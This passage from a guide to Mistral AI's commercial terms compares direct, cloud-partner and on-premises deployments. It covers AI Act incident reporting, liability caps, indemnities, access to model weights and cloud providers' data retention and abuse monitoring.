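Mistral also states that it supplies no high-risk AI systems, the permitted systems that the Act regulates most strictly. A customer that turns a Mistral system into a high-risk one, for example by using it to rank job applicants, must assess whether the result complies with the Act. Mistral must provide reasonable information for that assessment on request, but may protect its trade secrets.

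As far as the law requires, Mistral must also:

- publish a list of the products that the law covers, with the classification of each;
- provide documentation on what its models can and cannot do, and tell customers promptly about substantial changes to it;
- answer sufficiently precise requests for further information that the customer needs to comply, normally within 14 days.

Further duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for general-purpose models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. Mistral must monitor these risks, so customers must give it relevant information and cooperate with safety measures when it asks. If Mistral reasonably decides that a risk has become unacceptable, it may withdraw the model, but it must normally give reasonable notice and make commercially reasonable efforts to offer another.

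Customers must also report serious incidents to Mistral within 48 hours of learning of them, a rule that was still in the Additional Product Terms of 25 September 2026. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes death and serious harm to a person's health. A company that learns at 5 p.m. on a Friday that its app's advice has put a user in hospital with a serious injury must submit Mistral's form by 5 p.m. on Sunday, so it needs someone who can do this at weekends.

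The November 2025 clause attributes the deadline to Mistral's own duty to report incidents involving models with systemic risk, but it requires customers to report "any Serious Incident". It is unclear whether the deadline applies to customers who use only smaller models, though they would be safer reporting incidents anyway.

Under the same clause, customers may not report an incident with a Mistral product to the authorities unless AI laws require them to. If a report is required, they must make their best efforts to tell Mistral first. A customer who is unsure whether the law requires a report needs legal advice quickly, because the wrong choice could break either the law or the contract.

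## What changes when the models are bought through Azure, AWS or Google Cloud?

Companies can also buy Mistral's models from a cloud provider they already use, such as Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud. The provider normally runs the models on its own servers, and Mistral doesn't see the prompts. The provider's rules then replace Mistral's 30-day storage period and zero data retention setting. The customer also accepts a separate contract with Mistral, with different liability terms.

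### The partnerships

Google Cloud (2023) announced its partnership with Mistral on 13 December 2023. The non-exclusive agreement let Mistral distribute its open models, which anyone can download, and its proprietary models on Google's infrastructure. Codestral and Mistral Large became available on Vertex AI, Google's AI platform, in July 2024, according to Google Cloud (2024).

AWS's undated *Mistral AI models coming soon to Amazon Bedrock* announced that the models would join Bedrock, a service that offers several developers' models through one API. SiliconANGLE's *AWS brings Mistral AI’s open-source LLMs to Amazon Bedrock* (2024) reported the news on 23 February 2024. The models became generally available in March, according to AWS's *Mistral AI foundation models now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2024), and AWS (2024) added Mistral Large on 3 April.

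On 26 February 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced a multi-year partnership with Mistral and made Mistral Large available on Azure. Customers could pay for Mistral's models with money they had already committed to spend on Azure, which is one practical reason to buy there. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) expanded the partnership on 21 July 2026. They added two newer models to Microsoft Foundry, Azure's platform for building AI applications, and offered ways to run Mistral's models on a customer's own premises, even without an internet connection.

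Mistral AI's *Cloud*, a page of its technical documentation, also lists Snowflake, IBM watsonx and Outscale as partners.

### From the 2024 cloud terms to the 2026 terms

Microsoft hosts the copy of Mistral AI's cloud terms archived in October 2024, but the terms covered any cloud provider that distributed the models in Mistral's name. Mistral AI's partner-served deployment terms of 28 May 2026 also cover people who buy from a reseller and run the models on their own machines.

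| Clause | 2024 cloud terms | Terms of 28 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's access to data | Only if the customer allows it for support and the repair strictly requires it | Only if the customer puts data in a support request and the partner passes it on |
| Training on customers' data | No | No |
| Point of contact | The cloud provider | The cloud provider; not stated for resellers' customers |
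| Notice before Mistral withdraws a model | None stated | Six months |
| Customised models | Mistral owns them | The customer owns its own developments |
| Mistral's liability cap | 12 months' fees, including for the indemnity | 12 months' fees for the product concerned, with exceptions |
| Disputes | French law; Paris courts for customers in France, arbitration in Paris for others | California law and courts for US customers; French law and Paris courts for others |

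Under the 2024 terms, Mistral's API terms did not apply to customers who bought through a cloud partner, and its data processing agreement applied only to personal data that Mistral received during support. The 2026 terms keep this arrangement unless the partner's terms provide otherwise. For example, if a hospital complains to its cloud provider about a bad summary and attaches a patient's letter, and the provider forwards the letter to Mistral, Mistral becomes a processor of the patient's data. The hospital can avoid this by reproducing the problem with an invented letter.

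In 2024, customers had to send support requests to the cloud provider, and Mistral would not process any sent to it directly. The 2026 terms still require cloud customers to go to the cloud provider. However, Microsoft's catalogue entry for Mistral Medium 3 describes support for models in its category as "managed by the model provider". A customer who depends on that model should find out which company handles support before they need it.

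The six months' notice is an improvement for anyone with a product to maintain. If Mistral announces on 1 March that it will withdraw a model, existing customers can use it until at least 1 September, although new customers can't sign up. Customers have less protection if Mistral's agreement with the cloud provider ends, because the 2026 terms then end automatically and that clause has no notice period.

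Ownership of customised models has changed too. In 2024 Mistral owned all modified versions of its models, including those a customer had fine-tuned, although it promised not to use them. Under the 2026 terms, the customer owns any developments that the terms allow it to make to customise a product. Mistral still owns the underlying model, and the customer must stop using the customised version when the contract ends, even though it may still own the additions. It must also destroy any copy on its own machines and certify within seven days that it has done so.

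The liability cap may have fallen for customers who use several models. Suppose a company spends €5,000 a month on Mistral's models through AWS, including €1,000 on the model that causes a loss. The cap would be €60,000 under the 2024 terms, a year's fees for all the models, but €12,000 under the 2026 terms, a year's fees for that model alone.

The 2026 cap does not apply to:

- death or injury caused by negligence;
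- fraud;
- breach of the licence, the usage restrictions or confidentiality;
- anything for which the law forbids a limit.

The confidentiality exception is probably the most useful to the customer. If Mistral leaked a secret from a support request, the customer could claim more than 12 months' fees. Direct customers reportedly lost a similar exception in August 2026. The exceptions for the licence and restrictions cover rules that mainly bind the customer, whose own liability is uncapped in these terms. None of the exceptions mentions Mistral's indemnity for intellectual property claims, so the cap apparently still limits it, as it expressly did in the 2024 terms.

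In both versions, that indemnity also excludes claims that arise from combining Mistral's models with equipment it did not provide, and the 2026 version names the cloud provider's infrastructure. A cloud customer can't use the models without that infrastructure. The 2026 exclusion applies only "to the extent" that the combination causes the claim, so a claim about the model itself should still be covered, but Mistral has an argument against cloud customers that it would not have against direct ones.

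Under the 2024 terms, changes took effect 30 days after the provider posted them or the customer otherwise received notice. The 2026 terms have no general clause on updates, so it is unclear how Mistral would bind an existing customer to a new version.

### Models that Azure sells itself

Azure customers may have a better indemnity, depending on the model they choose. Microsoft divides the Foundry catalogue into models that Azure sells directly and models from partners and the community. Microsoft's *Mistral-Large-3* lists Mistral Large 3 as "Direct from Azure", while Mistral Medium 3 appears among the partner models.

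Customers license the directly sold models under their agreement with Microsoft, plus Microsoft's specific terms for Mistral. Mistral promises to cover claims that its products infringe a patent, copyright or trademark or misuse a trade secret. The promise covers reasonable lawyers' fees and has four exclusions, compared with ten in the partner-served terms. The exclusion for combinations doesn't apply to equipment that the documentation authorises or recommends, which should protect a customer who runs the model on Azure as instructed.

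The customer's obligation to cover claims is also narrower. It applies to claims related to use that breaks the terms, whereas under the partner-served terms the customer must cover any claim related to its own product, even if it followed every rule.

Microsoft's Mistral-specific terms contain no liability cap, though the customer's main agreement may have one. They also don't mention the partner-served terms, whose wording is broad enough to cover any use through a cloud provider. If both sets of terms apply, it is unclear which indemnity prevails. A customer choosing a model for a product with a high risk of copyright claims should ask Microsoft in writing which one does.

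### Access to the weights

Some customers can access a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, under what Mistral calls Specific Access. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying Mistral, so the weights are highly confidential under the contract.

The 2024 terms had detailed security rules. Only authorised employees could access the model weights, and each needed a confidentiality commitment, training and a unique identifier. The customer could not copy the weights outside the cloud provider's infrastructure. The 2026 terms replace these rules with a general duty to protect the weights at least as strictly as the customer protects its own secrets of similar sensitivity. A separate clause requires reasonable care, even if the customer's own standards are lower.

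Mistral can use watermarks, hidden marks in each customer's copy of the model, to trace a leak. The marks don't give Mistral access to the copy or the customer's data. Under the 2024 terms, Mistral kept a record of the marks and destroyed its own copy of the marked model after delivery. Only the customer then had the marked model, so the customer would find it hard to argue that a leak came from Mistral.

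Under the 2024 terms, if weights leaked, Mistral had to appoint and pay an independent expert to trace them. If the expert traced the leak to a customer, Mistral had to send that customer the report, and could end the contract immediately and demand compensation. The customer could not comment publicly on the leak without Mistral's written consent. The 2026 terms keep the watermark but omit this procedure, including the customer's right to see the report.

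The deadline for reporting security incidents also changed. In 2024 customers had to notify Mistral immediately, and no later than 24 hours after learning of the incident. The 2026 terms require immediate notice of actual unauthorised access or disclosure, but set no 24-hour limit. For a security incident that may lead to access or disclosure, the confidentiality clause requires prompt notice. Suppose a company discovers that a former contractor's password still opens the folder with the weights, but the logs show that nobody has used it. Under the 2024 terms the company would have had to report this immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. Under the 2026 terms it probably still has to report it, but promptly rather than immediately.

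The 2024 security rules applied only to models whose weights were not public. The 2026 definition covers any product whose weights the customer can access. Read literally, that includes Mistral's open models, but the terms exclude public information from the confidentiality duty, so customers probably don't have to guard weights that anyone can download.

### Who keeps the prompts and watches for abuse?

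Mistral's promise not to access or train on data doesn't bind the cloud provider, which has the prompts on its servers. Each provider has its own rules.

**Azure.** For models that Azure sells directly, Microsoft does not share prompts or answers with the developer, and nobody may use them to train foundation models without the customer's permission. Microsoft monitors for abuse as follows:

1. Algorithms look for signs that a customer is breaking the rules.
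2. If they find any, the system may select a sample of prompts and answers for review.
3. AI models normally review the sample without storing it.
4. If necessary, authorised Microsoft employees read the content from a separate store in the customer's region. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, these employees work there too.

Microsoft's privacy page gives no time limit for this store. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, gave a limit of 30 days in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, an answer on a Microsoft forum to a question about OpenAI's models. The same monitoring system now covers all directly sold models, so 30 days is a reasonable guess for Mistral's, though it isn't a contractual promise.

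"Managed customers", a group that the privacy page does not define, can apply for modified abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves, it stops storing prompts for human review, but automated checks may continue. If those checks find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask it to turn human review back on. A customer can confirm that this storage is off by checking that "ContentLogging" is "false" in its Azure settings. Separately, some features store conversation histories and uploaded files, which the customer can delete at any time.

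Where prompts are processed depends on how the customer deploys the model. Microsoft announced Mistral Large 4 in Foundry on 29 October 2026 with Global and EU DataZone options. A Global deployment may process prompts in any region that hosts the model, so a customer who needs processing to stay in the EU should choose the EU DataZone. The model entered Foundry as a public preview on the same day it left preview at Mistral, and Azure's preview features may have different privacy practices.

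The arrangement is simpler in Foundry's older portal for partner models that Microsoft hosts and bills by use. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, Microsoft acts as processor, does not share prompts with the developer and does not train on them. If the customer enables content filtering, an automated service screens prompts and answers in transit. The page mentions neither storage for human review nor a retention period. Microsoft may, however, give the developer the customer's contact details and usage volume, so Mistral may know who its Azure customers are.

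**AWS.** AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in its European Sovereign Cloud edition, describes automated checks for breaches of AWS's rules and the model developers' rules. AWS stores inputs and outputs for abuse detection only for certain OpenAI and Anthropic models. No Mistral model is listed, so customers using Mistral's models apparently don't need to apply for zero data retention to avoid this storage.

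Images that appear to show child sexual abuse are an exception. AWS may block the request, store and review the image, and report it to the authorities. The page describes no way to opt out of the automated checks. If AWS suspects a breach, it may email the address on the customer's account to ask for an explanation. It may suspend a customer who doesn't reply, so a company could lose access if nobody checks that address.

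**Google Cloud.** Customers enable each model from its entry in Google's catalogue, according to Google Cloud's *Mistral AI models*. Mistral AI describes the models there as fully managed, meaning the customer runs no servers. We have not found Google's retention period, monitoring practices or opt-outs for these models. Mistral's terms don't settle these points, so a customer with sensitive data should get Google's answers in writing before sending any.

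### Which rules on use apply?

Mistral AI's Usage Policy of 28 November 2025 expressly does not apply to products hosted on a partner's or customer's infrastructure, or to Mistral's open models. An app that suggests exercises for back pain might therefore break the policy's rule against unqualified health advice if it uses a model on Mistral's own platform, but not if it uses one on Azure. Mistral has since updated the policy, so a customer should check whether the exclusion remains.

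The terms for partner-served models have fewer restrictions. Customers must obey the law and respect other people's rights, and may not reverse-engineer the models, test their security or resell them as a standalone product. The cloud provider's own rules also apply, such as Microsoft's code of conduct for the models it sells directly. Customers no longer have to warn everyone who sees an answer that it might be wrong, as they did under the 2024 terms, but they still may not pass answers off as human work.

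The Usage Policy's exclusion of partner deployments is only partial. The partner-served terms say customers must follow the policy when they use products that generate audio, and they ban any use that violates Mistral's policies. It is unclear whether this general ban makes the whole Usage Policy apply to partner deployments despite the exclusion. The duties under AI laws in Mistral's Additional Terms also apply to cloud customers, so those who buy through AWS are still contractually required to report serious incidents to Mistral.

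### The customer's own machines

A company can install the models on its own machines under an order form with Mistral. Mistral AI's additional terms of 25 March 2026 make the customer responsible for configuring and repairing the infrastructure, even if the customer follows Mistral's recommendations. The customer must immediately report any actual or suspected leak and pay for the steps Mistral reasonably requests to limit the damage.

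Mistral can't measure usage on its own servers, so it relies on reports and inspections. If a subscription limits the number of users, pages or machines, the customer must report its usage every quarter. The clause gives two conflicting deadlines, the fifth day after the quarter ends and dates such as 31 January and 30 April. Reporting by the fifth day is safer.

Mistral may audit the customer once a year, on ten business days' notice, and enter its premises and computer systems. If it finds unauthorised use, it can charge the unpaid fees or order the customer to destroy the copies. The customer also pays for the audit if it has broken the contract. Customers who buy through a reseller get 30 business days' notice, and the auditor must be an outside company with no competing interests.

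The table combines these rules with Mistral AI's March 2026 Data Processing Addendum. For cloud customers, the addendum covers only personal data that Mistral handles for support.

| | Direct API | Cloud partner | Customer's own infrastructure, under an order form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Mistral receives Input and Output | The provider hosts the data; Mistral sees only what reaches it through support | The customer hosts the data; Mistral receives usage reports where the subscription has a limit |
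| Retention | Normally 30 days, or only until the answer with zero data retention | Azure: no period stated; AWS: no routine storage of Mistral prompts for abuse detection; Google: untraced | The customer decides |
| Abuse monitoring | Mistral, unless zero data retention is active | Azure: Microsoft, with human review possible for directly sold models; AWS: automated; Google: untraced | None by Mistral in the additional terms |
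| Support | Mistral | The provider under Mistral's terms; Microsoft's entry for Medium 3 names the model provider | The customer repairs its infrastructure; the additional terms cover no other support |
| Audit rights | The customer may audit how Mistral handles personal data | The customer may audit Mistral's handling of support data; Mistral has no right to audit the customer | Mistral may audit the customer once a year |
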